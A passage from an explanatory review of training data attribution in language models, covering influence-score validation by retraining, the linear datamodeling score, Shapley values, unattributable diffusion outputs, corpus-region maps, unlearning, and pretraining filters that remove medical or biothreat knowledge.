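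Removing the influential sentences did more harm for every construction in every model. The extra loss in accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows five of the constructions, with the ungrammatical version in brackets:

| Example | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | Influential indirect sentences removed | Direct evidence in the top 60,000 |
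|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dress (dresses) crumples | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 18.7% |
| Craig explored that grocery store (stores) | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 3.8% |
| A sketch of lights doesn't (don't) appear | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 34.1% |
| Only (Even) Bill would ever complain | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 1.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized (criticized Karen) | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | under 0.1% |

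The effect was specific to the construction. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points compared with the full model, while removing the evidence for another construction lowered it by 0.3. Shared vocabulary did not explain the effect, since accuracy usually changed little when Dai and colleagues instead removed the 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores.

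The largest losses don't necessarily mean that the models lost an ability. On the construction in the last row, the full models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so they had barely learned it. After the removal they scored 6.3%, which means they consistently preferred the wrong sentence. The seven constructions on which the full models scored above 85% are more convincing evidence of lost ability, with extra losses of 3.2 to 11.7 points.

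Direct evidence made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences and never more than 34.1%. These figures depend partly on how many of the top-ranked sentences are counted. Among the top 100, direct evidence made up the majority for four of the constructions, including 90% for sentences with "there is" or "there are". Some constructions are also too rare for direct evidence to fill much of the longer list. For one of them, the rules matched only about 0.01% of the corpus, or roughly 240 sentences, which is less than 1% of 60,000.

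The cut-off also makes it hard to compare grammar with reasoning and facts. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 passages, which were 0.01% of their sample. A list 250 times as long, in proportion to the sample, would almost certainly have included more loosely related text.

### What the indirect sentences have in common

Many of the indirect sentences show part of the construction. One test uses sentences in which a word such as "themselves" has to agree with a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". An influential sentence for this test, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the same agreement between subject and pronoun but no relative clause.

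To measure this, Dai and colleagues broke each rule for direct evidence into its structural conditions and counted how many each sentence met. They could do this usefully for 11 constructions. The influential indirect sentences met the conditions 1.3 to 62 times as often as random sentences, with a median of 4.7 times. Their BM25 scores were only 15% to 33% higher than those of random sentences.

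Some of the evidence labelled indirect is fairly direct. For three constructions, the rules count a sentence as direct evidence only if it uses words from the test's vocabulary. "Those products" shows the agreement between "those" and a plural noun that one test requires, but it counts as indirect because "products" is not in that vocabulary. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the sentences by hand, so nobody knows how many such cases remain.

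The same sentences often matter for several constructions. The indirect evidence for two constructions overlapped by 11.7% on average when they belonged to the same grammatical category and by 5.8% when they belonged to different ones, compared with about 2.5% expected for two random sets of 60,000 sentences from this corpus.

Dai and colleagues then grouped the constructions by this overlap alone, repeatedly joining those with the most sentences in common. This recovered three of the five categories with more than one construction: agreement between determiners and nouns, agreement between subjects and verbs, and binding, which governs what pronouns such as "herself" can refer to. It did not recover the other two, quantifiers and words such as "ever" that need a context like "only" or "not". It also joined a construction with "not" to one with "there aren't", perhaps because both involve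 negation.

The grouping used no information about the linguists' categories, so the match supports the view that the influence scores reflect real grammatical structure. But the two constructions with the greatest overlap, 38%, differ by little more than an adjective ("that store" and "that grey store"), and almost any method would have grouped them. Binding is a better test because its four constructions look quite different. For grammar, then, a "source" is a large set of ordinary sentences that each contain part of a pattern, and related constructions share many of these sentences.

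## Do influence scores predict what happens when the data is removed?

An influence score predicts how a model would differ if a document were removed from its training data. Researchers can test this by retraining the model without the document and comparing the results. This rarely works for a single document, because its effect is tiny and the randomness of training can hide it, so researchers usually remove many documents at once.

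### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Remove a random share of the documents, for instance 1%, and add up their influence scores. The sum is the predicted rise in the query's loss.
2. Retrain without those documents and measure the actual rise.
3. Repeat this for M random selections, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rises.

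If no two values are tied, the formula is

LDS = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (M(M² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of the j-th removal. A value of 1 means that the scores put the removals in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than chance. Here is an invented example with five removals:

| Removal | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
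|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.062 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.058 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.090 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.050 | 0.110 | 5 | 5 |

B and C are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. It is this high even though the loss rose roughly two to three times as much as predicted, because the LDS checks only the order. A high value therefore does not confirm a claim about how much a document matters. Random removal also leaves most of every kind of text in place, so a high LDS is weak evidence of what would happen if all the Turkish text were removed.

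Computing the LDS takes less compute than removing documents one by one, but Jiao and colleagues note that it can still take hundreds of training runs. They consider it infeasible for all but fairly small language models.

### Early doubts

Doubts about these predictions predate their use on large language models. Basu and colleagues published *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* in 2021, and Matlin and colleagues cite it for errors in influence estimates for neural networks. As described earlier, Bae and colleagues responded in 2022 that the repaired formula addresses a narrower question about the finished model.

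That supports the formula, but the scores are useful for tracing an ability's origin only if they also predict how retraining without the data would change the model.

### A small model learning arithmetic

Lee and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with the small arithmetic models described earlier. Half of the training text came from the web. The other half was arithmetic in four forms, with an equal number of tokens in each:

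- Worked examples stated a problem and then each step of the solution, in the same format as the test.
- Primitive facts were single sums such as 88 × 2 = 176, which never fed into one another.
- Verbal procedures described the steps in English.
- Code traces wrote them as lines of a program.

The training text included problems that required multiplying and then adding, the reverse of the order in the 200 test problems.

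Lee and colleagues scored blocks of 512 tokens with MAGIC, which differentiates through the training steps. Over the whole training run of their 86-million-parameter model, the overflow described earlier spoiled about 45% of the scores. When they limited the size of the numbers, the LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure comes from only 12 removals, too few to rule out a moderate true correlation, and chance alone would produce correlations that large at least half the time.

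Short stretches of training worked much better. These are the results for the four 100-step stretches of the 152-million-parameter model, using the 48 removals described earlier:

| Problems solved at the start of the stretch | Median LDS over eight queries |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The full training run had 91,553 steps, so each stretch covers about a thousandth of it. In the smaller model, influence scores predicted poorly over longer stretches. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Small batches also seemed to make the predictions worse, but Lee and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so they cannot tell which matters more.

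The number of problems solved changed by only a few during these stretches, and the jump in accuracy came later.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a plain dot product of gradients, taken at the start of each stretch. The LDS of these scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.21, yet the rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful. A researcher who read only the top-ranked text would probably have believed them. Many of the findings in the last two sections could have the same problem, because they rest on judging whether the top-ranked passages look relevant.

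### The same document in a different run

Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a 2025 paper by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, on how strongly the leave-one-out effect depends on the randomness of training. Suppose changing only the random seed makes the loss on a query vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one document shifts it by 0.0001. Measuring the document's effect with a standard error half the size of that effect would take about 80,000 training runs with the document and 80,000 without it.

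Lee and colleagues avoided this noise by restarting every comparison from the same saved model, with the data in the same order. Each score therefore describes only one run. To test whether the scores hold for other runs, they ranked the same blocks in four stretches of training that differed only in batch size, optimizer or a stabilising constant. The rank correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Runs with different random seeds agreed no better, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would.

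If each block's effect had one part common to all runs and another specific to each run, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that the common part explains about 9% of the variation in the rankings. The passage that taught the model to add would then be different almost every time someone trained the model.

This result may be an extreme case, because arithmetic blocks of the same type are nearly interchangeable. The only page about an obscure person might rank high in every run for a question about that person, but arithmetic queries cannot test this.

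### Deleting a whole type of text

The patterns by type of text did hold across seeds, optimizers and model sizes. Lee and colleagues took the 5% of blocks with the most helpful scores and compared each type's share of those blocks with its share of the text. Worked examples and primitive facts were over-represented in the top 5% while the model was learning.

They then deleted each type from the training text of the 152-million-parameter model. Starting from the point where it solved 17 problems, they removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks, trained on the rest eight times over and repeated this with three random seeds:

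| Blocks removed | Problems solved, out of 200 | Share of the most helpful 5%, relative to share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| All worked examples | 0 | 2.64 |
| All primitive facts | 126 | 2.14 |
| All code traces | 139 | 1.39 |
| All verbal procedures | 144 | 1.21 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 | 0.16 |
| Random blocks | 148 | |

For the four types of arithmetic, the order of the losses matches the order in the last column. A random order would match one time in 24. Removing web text seemed to help, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data, which could explain the gain.

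The scores did not show in which direction each type of text would push the model. Worked examples were almost as over-represented among the most harmful 5% of blocks (2.43 times their share) as among the most helpful. This showed that the model was sensitive to them, but only deleting them showed that it needed them. Their average score was close to zero and changed sign from one stretch to another, so adding up the scores, as the LDS does, would not have predicted that the model would solve nothing without them.

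The model may have needed the worked examples partly for their format. They are the only type of data written like the test, so a model trained without them could have learned some arithmetic and still failed every problem. Primitive facts are better evidence, since they share neither the test's format nor its chained steps and still came second. The 86-million-parameter model also solved no problems when worked examples were deleted, but its smaller loss from deleting primitive facts could have been due to chance.

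Attribution over a short stretch of training can also miss the effect of earlier data. Lee and colleagues gave the same 800 steps of mathematical training to two 86-million-parameter models, one pretrained on code and the other on web text. The model pretrained on code solved 130 problems, while the other solved 26. Scores computed within the mathematical phase were accurate for both models (LDS above 0.99), but they cover only the text in that phase and so don't measure the code's contribution.

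### Removing a known pattern and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues, also in November 2026, ran the test in the opposite order. They first chose a property of the text, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full corpus and another without the sentences that had the property. If the second model failed on test items that the first got right, the missing sentences were presumably the reason. The researchers then checked whether influence scores for the first model identified those sentences.

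The grammar tests were pairs of sentences of which only one is correct. For each training sentence, they subtracted its influence on the incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one, then counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. The table gives the results for models with 356 million parameters, using the best of three gradient methods:

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, sentences removed | Share of the top ten with the property |
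|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
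| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) worked best for grammar, and TrackStar was slightly better for facts. Comparing gradients without any curvature correction did worst overall and found only 12% for reflexives such as "himself".

Even the low figures are far better than random selection. For the Wikipedia model, the sentences removed for all the facts made up only 1.2% of the corpus. The figures also slightly understate how well the methods work, because the filters made mistakes. In a manual check, the filter for questions like "Which girls ran?" found only 62% of the real cases, and 38% of the sentences it selected were wrong.

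However, BM25, the search-engine formula, found the reflexives every time, since the two sentences in each pair differ only in that word. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found, 96% contained the same reflexive as the test sentence, such as "himself". For reflexives and for words such as "anymore", far fewer of the top-ranked sentences had the pattern when the method had no incorrect sentence for comparison, and someone tracing an ordinary answer doesn't have one.

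### Why the results for facts are weak

Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, unless that entity was very common.

The Wikipedia model gave the right answer for 659 of the facts that the corpus supported, and the model trained without the sentences still gave the right answer for 398 of them, or 60%. It also gave the right answer for 158 facts that the first model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to competition between answers. For instance, without the text about Warsaw, "Warsaw" no longer ranks above "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

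Randomness probably contributed too, because each model was trained only once and the two models saw their text in different orders. If so, some of the 261 facts that disappeared were lost by chance, and no method could have traced them to the deleted sentences.

The top-ranked sentences fit the earlier finding that facts often depend on text that doesn't state them. For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About a fifth were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length probably moved these fragments up the ranking, since it gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

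### Invented facts and diluted scores

Fine-tuning a model on invented facts makes the test cleaner, because the model cannot have learned them anywhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* to build a benchmark called CATT. They taught Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, that functions with made-up names always return a certain value. They varied how many documents taught each fact and added distractors, which copied the wording of the test question but concerned other functions.

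When each fact had one document, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. TRAK, an older method that compresses gradients by random projection, did so about 90% of the time. When each fact had 50 documents, EK-FAC's top 50 contained 45% of them, and TRAK's contained less than 10%. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function names were unique.

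Low scores are partly correct here, because if 50 documents teach the same fact, removing one changes very little. But these documents should still have scored higher than documents about other functions, and they often did not.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the next token, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

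The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. The factor 1 − p shrinks it for every token the model predicts confidently. The factor is 0.5 for a token with probability 0.5, but only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. Once a model has learned a fact, it confidently predicts the tokens that state it, so those tokens add almost nothing to the document's score. Most of the score then comes from less predictable words that have nothing to do with the fact.

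Dropping the factor and averaging only the highest token scores in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. This partly corrects the weakness described earlier, that a document can score close to zero because the finished model has already learned what it teaches.

Retraining supports the correction. On FTRACE-TREX, an older collection of facts with known supporting texts, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained with eight random seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK scores and by 40% with the factor left out. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the fall from 30% to 46%. The standard scores had therefore missed much of the text that the models depended on.

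### Practical tasks as a test

Jiao and colleagues' benchmark, DATE-LM, avoids repeated retraining by testing attribution methods on three practical tasks: tracing facts, choosing training data and finding unsafe examples. For the last task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The methods became much worse at finding them when the ordinary conversations included refusals of harmful requests, which are safe but look similar to the unsafe examples.

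No method was best at every task, and simpler tools, including language models used as classifiers, sometimes did as well or better. A classifier can recognise unsafe text without any information about the model trained on it, so success at recognising unsafe text doesn't show that a method can predict the effect of removing it.

### Do the methods agree with each other?

Methods that measure the same thing should rank documents similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Each method ranked 1,000 documents per model.

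Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little across model sizes and families. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on text embeddings. Without retraining, the comparison can't show which method is right, but two uncorrelated rankings cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with the true effects of removal.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with a low overall correlation may still agree on which of two documents matters more. For each query, they fitted a simple model that used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When both methods came from the same family, these predictions were often right more than 75% of the time. However, the fitted model can reverse a ranking when that improves the prediction, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as a perfect match.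 Some of the apparent agreement may come from such reversals.

Two versions of the same formula can produce different rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues computed K-FAC and EK-FAC scores with random projection and with the query batching that Grosse and colleagues used. On a small set of 16 sentence pairs per pattern, the rank correlations between the two approaches were between 0.20 and 0.75. Correcting the eigenvalues, which is how EK-FAC differs from K-FAC, barely changed the rankings (correlations of 0.97 or higher). But the shares of correct sentences in the top ten were similar, and query batching was at most six percentage points behind the best version.

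### Judging attribution by its use in pretraining

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should instead be judged by whether it helps developers decide what to train on next. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it, while an explanation, such as "text with written-out intermediate steps helps arithmetic", can be tested on new text and turned into a filter. Matlin is also the senior author of the arithmetic study, which fits this argument because rankings of single blocks did not carry over between runs but patterns by type did.

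Matlin and colleagues propose a test that compares ways of selecting training text. One group of models would train on new text selected by a property that attribution had revealed. Other groups would train on text selected by methods that need less compute, such as a quality classifier or the loss of an existing model. Every approach would get the same total compute, including the compute used to find the property. They say their position fails if the other methods do as well. They report no experiments of their own.

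The closest existing example is the work on toxic language by Coalson and colleagues, who used a small model to choose which tokens to suppress. The same selection also reduced toxicity in models with up to a billion parameters, but all the models were trained on the same text. Matlin and colleagues note that this leaves open whether the result would carry over to another corpus, or whether a toxicity classifier would have done as well with less compute.

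This standard is more useful to developers than to someone asking where an ability came from. An account of a past training run can be correct without helping anyone plan the next one. Matlin and colleagues also acknowledge that a filter can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation behind it.

### Which claims have been tested, and in how large a model?

The evidence from retraining is strongest for short periods of training and small models:

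| Claim | Study | Largest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rank random removals over 100 steps of pretraining | Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters | LDS of 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Scores rank random removals over a whole pretraining run | Lee and colleagues | 86 million | LDS of about 0.2 |
| Scores predict random removals in fine-tuning | Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion | Close match when removing 1% |
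| Removing high-scoring pretraining text harms grammar more than removing random text | Dai and colleagues | 67 million | Yes, for all 15 constructions |
| Removing high-scoring fine-tuning text harms reading comprehension more than removing random text | Ruis and colleagues | 7 billion | 38% accuracy against 57% |
| Scores lead back to text with a known property | Sindlinger and colleagues | 356 million | 26% to 86% of the top ten |
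| Suppressing high-scoring tokens in pretraining reduces toxic language | Coalson and colleagues | 1 billion | Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 |

The best-known findings come from larger models. Nobody has removed the top-ranked passages and repeated pretraining for the 52-billion-parameter model that Grosse and colleagues studied, or for the 7- and 35-billion-parameter models in which Ruis and colleagues traced reasoning. Chang and colleagues checked their scores in an 8-billion-parameter model by training it for one more step on the passages rather than removing them. For models of this size, the claim that particular pretraining passages produced an ability still rests on the scores and on how relevant the passages look.

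## If no single document is needed, can an ability be traced to kinds of text?

The leave-one-out effect can be zero for every document that taught the model something. Suppose two documents in a corpus state that the invented village of Orlen lies on the river Tave, and a model needs only one of them to learn this. If a developer removes just one document and retrains the model, it still learns the fact from the other. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though a model retrained without both would not learn the fact.

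Overdetermination occurs when several sources would each have been enough for a model to learn something, so removing any one of them changes nothing. It must be very common in web text. Thousands of pages name the capital of France, and a model that can add was trained on far more worked sums than it needed.

Influence scores have a milder form of the same problem. Because the loss changes smoothly, a second statement of a fact still makes the model slightly more confident, so its score is small rather than zero. But the sum of these small scores tends to understate the effect of removing the whole group, as it did for the hundred 9s in the one-parameter example.

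### Dividing the credit

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Applied to training data, it imagines adding the documents one at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. Each document gets credit for the improvement that comes with its arrival. Its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. For the two documents about Orlen there are only two orders:

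| Order of arrival | Credit to the first document | Credit to the second document |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 | 0 |
| Second, then first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For N documents the formula is

φ(z) = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {z}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of documents that does not contain z, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on S alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the documents in which exactly those in S come before z. The values always add up to the difference in performance between training on everything and training on nothing, so the credit for a learned fact is always divided among the documents. If any one of 1,000 documents would have been enough to teach the fact, each gets a thousandth of the credit.

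Dividing the credit can hide whether the model needs both documents or only one of them. Suppose one document places Orlen on the Tave, another gives the sea that the Tave flows into, and the question is which sea the village's water reaches. The model needs both documents to answer, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. Their Shapley values are still one half each, the same as when either document is enough. A developer deciding what to delete needs to tell these two cases apart.

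The calculation also takes too many training runs for a real corpus. An exact answer requires training a model on every possible subset, which means more than a million models for 20 documents. Sampling random orders of the documents reduces the number, but even a single order takes one training run per document, about as many as measuring every leave-one-out effect. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) notes that valuing data requires models for many subsets of sources, and builds an image generator from parts that can be recombined without retraining.

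### Images that depend on no single source

Dai and Gifford, two researchers at MIT, used a related design to measure leave-one-out effects exactly in diffusion models that generate images. They described the method in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), and *Nature Communications* published their full study in August 2026 as "Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable". A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears, using a neural network to predict the noise at each step.

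Dai and Gifford replaced the single network with an ensemble, usually of 22 networks, and averaged their predictions. Each network was trained on about half of the images. A source could be one image, all the works of one artist or all the photographs of one celebrity, and each source was used to train a different combination of networks. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 networks out of 22, enough for every source to have its own combination. To remove a source, they switched off every network trained on it and, without any retraining, generated the picture again from the same noise.

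A generated picture's counterfactual radius is the distance between it and the most different alternative produced by leaving out one source. If the radius is small, no single source made much difference. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports this radius for 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law. At the larger sizes, removing any one image, or everything by one artist, often made no visible difference to the picture. In some cases, even removing a training image that closely matched the picture changed nothing visible.

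Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) reported this as meaning that most images from models with large datasets can't be traced back to their training data. The preprint's evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Only 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever source was missing. They came from an ensemble that drew black-and-white digits, with its training images grouped into 190 sources. For ordinary pictures, whether an image counts as "unattributable" depends on how small a change one is willing to ignore.

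The ensemble could also exaggerate the effect. Half of its networks never see a given source, so it may depend on that source less than an ordinary model would. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, and MIT reports that the influence of single sources declined in those models too.

The larger difficulty is overdetermination. Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output the same, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That is correct for single pieces, but removing either of the two documents about Orlen also leaves the output the same, and together they are the only reason the model knows the fact. Dai and Gifford acknowledge in the preprint that they did not remove combinations of sources. When they treated each of ten classes of digits or clothing as a single source, removing a class generally made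 pictures of it rarer, by about as much as retraining without it did.

MIT says it is an open question whether language models behave the same way. They probably do for widely repeated facts and common skills, but if a fact appears on only one page, no other page can supply it.

The image results suggest studying groups of training examples instead of single ones. *GUDA* (2026) does this for diffusion models, estimating how a picture would change if a whole artistic style or class of object had been absent from training. For language models, the equivalent is to trace an ability to corpus regions, which are groups of documents that share a topic, format or source.

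### A map of 576 corpus regions

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues drew such a map for OLMo3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They needed a fully open model because they had to know which documents it had trained on, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* explains.

They sorted the training documents with an existing classification system, WebOrganizer, which has 24 topics (such as health, politics or literature) and 24 formats (such as news article, tutorial or customer support). Pairing each topic with each format gives 576 regions. The largest region holds over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so the researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, about 5.7 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar. A region's score for a test is the average score of its sampled documents.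 They then rescaled each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the 576 regions.

The four tests separate social from scientific subjects and reasoning from knowledge. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge is the set of science questions mentioned earlier. The other two tests are the social-science and the science and engineering parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Matlin and colleagues compared the tests' scores across all 576 regions:

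| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with SocialIQA's scores | Score for customer-support text about literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | | +16.00 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.06 | −7.31 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | 0.22 | −1.92 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | 0.09 | −5.75 |

The other three tests correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Knowledge of social science therefore seems to draw on much the same regions as science, especially technical documentation, while SocialIQA draws on literature, writing about social life, and formats where people ask for help.

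SocialIQA is only one test, however, and its questions differ in style from exam questions. Some of the contrast may come from that difference rather than from social reasoning.

The highest score for SocialIQA also needs careful reading, because it belongs to an odd and tiny region, customer-support text about literature. This region has about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens, out of more than 2 trillion tokens in the classified corpus, and only 12 of the 576 regions contain less text. Its high score means that its average document has gradients similar to those of the test questions. Academic writing on science and technology has about 1,300 times as many documents, so it could contribute more in total even if its average were a thousand times lower. Matlin and colleagues deliberately took equal samples from the regions to measure small ones properly, and they note that finding the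 regions with the largest total influence would need a sample in natural proportions.

Even a total would not show how much of the ability each region supplied, because TrackStar's scores do not measure the size of an effect. The scores are also rescaled, so a negative score means only that a region is below average for that test.

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Matlin and colleagues added two other seven-billion-parameter models trained on different open datasets. They report that the effect of forgetting selected text also appeared in both, but that the map was specific to each model and its corpus.

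### Does forgetting the high-scoring text damage the ability?

Pretraining OLMo3-7B again without a region would have cost far too much, so Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model forget chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they made the model forget the 200 documents with the highest scores for a test. In a separate run, it forgot random documents from the same topic. They repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs of runs for each test:

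| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from forgetting high-scoring documents | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The effect on SocialIQA is clear but small. The intervals for the two MMLU tests include zero, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage.

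The size of the random control sets is uncertain. In the June version of the paper, they are the same size as the targeted sets, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the group's later results page, gives them 1,000 documents, five times as many. Larger control sets would make the SocialIQA result more impressive and could also explain why random forgetting did more damage on ARC-Challenge.

More importantly, this comparison provides little evidence about the map, because both sets of documents in each pair come from the same topic. It tests whether scores pick out the right documents within a topic, not whether literature matters more to social reasoning than transport does. A separate series of runs tested that question more directly by making the model forget 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, but the results are weak. Forgetting text about education and jobs lowered scores the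 most on average across the four tests, including a 2.7-point drop on SocialIQA. But on all four tests, forgetting random documents from the whole corpus did about as much damage as forgetting documents from a typical topic, or more, so most of the differences between topics are hard to separate from the general harm that unlearning does.

Matlin and colleagues also tested whether sorting by topic helps. They compared unlearning the top documents in the highest-scoring topic with unlearning the top documents regardless of topic. Choosing by topic concentrated the damage on the intended test for SocialIQA but not for either MMLU test. Performance on ARC-Challenge barely changed, so they left it out of the comparison. They conclude that the scores imperfectly predict how much unlearning will harm an ability.

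Unlearning is also a poor substitute for never having trained on the text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that at most a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing methods for making a finished model resist harmful use. If an ability returns that quickly, the model had probably kept much of it.

### Leaving a kind of text out from the start

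O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models without the text in question. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology that could be misused. They trained an ordinary model until it answered about half the questions correctly.

For the filtered models, they listed technical terms from 24,453 papers and removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They trained for slightly longer on the remaining text so that every model saw 550 billion tokens.

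The filtered models did poorly on the biology questions, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Even as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats did not readily restore the knowledge. The models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, which suggests that they lacked the facts but could reason about them.

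This is direct evidence that a class of documents was necessary, though the class was broad. In the last stage of pretraining, one version of the filter passed the documents flagged by a word list to a classifier that assessed their content. This lowered the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged. The experiment doesn't show which part of the removed text the knowledge came from.

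In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering out whole documents with filtering out individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. One set of models trained without the documents that a classifier had marked as medical. Another set trained on all the documents, but with each medical token replaced by a placeholder that the models were not trained to predict.

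One measure of the loss is how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The largest model trained without medical documents did no better than an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. When medical tokens were removed instead of whole documents, the ordinary model needed less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The models trained on the filtered data also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

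The gap between 30 and 7,000 is another case of overdetermination, this time at the level of regions. The model could learn about medicine from medical documents and from scattered remarks in other documents, so it still learned a good deal when the medical documents were removed. Rathi and Radford recall a similar surprise with GPT-2, whose developers trained it on English documents. Some of these contained a sentence or two of French, and the model picked up basic French from them, even though a map of the documents by topic and format would not have shown a French region.

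Neither experiment used influence scores. The researchers chose the text by subject, and medical knowledge unsurprisingly comes from medical text. The literature result for SocialIQA is more interesting because few people would have guessed it, but nobody has pretrained a model without that text to see whether social reasoning suffers. The closest example of scores and deletion agreeing is the small arithmetic model that Lee and colleagues trained, which solved no problems after they deleted every worked example.

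### Facts that appear only once

Some properties that affect an ability don't belong to any region of the training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, studied how a model's ability to make discoveries depends on the share of its training examples whose facts appear exactly once. They call such facts monofacts. A monofact is the opposite of an overdetermined fact because it has only one source.

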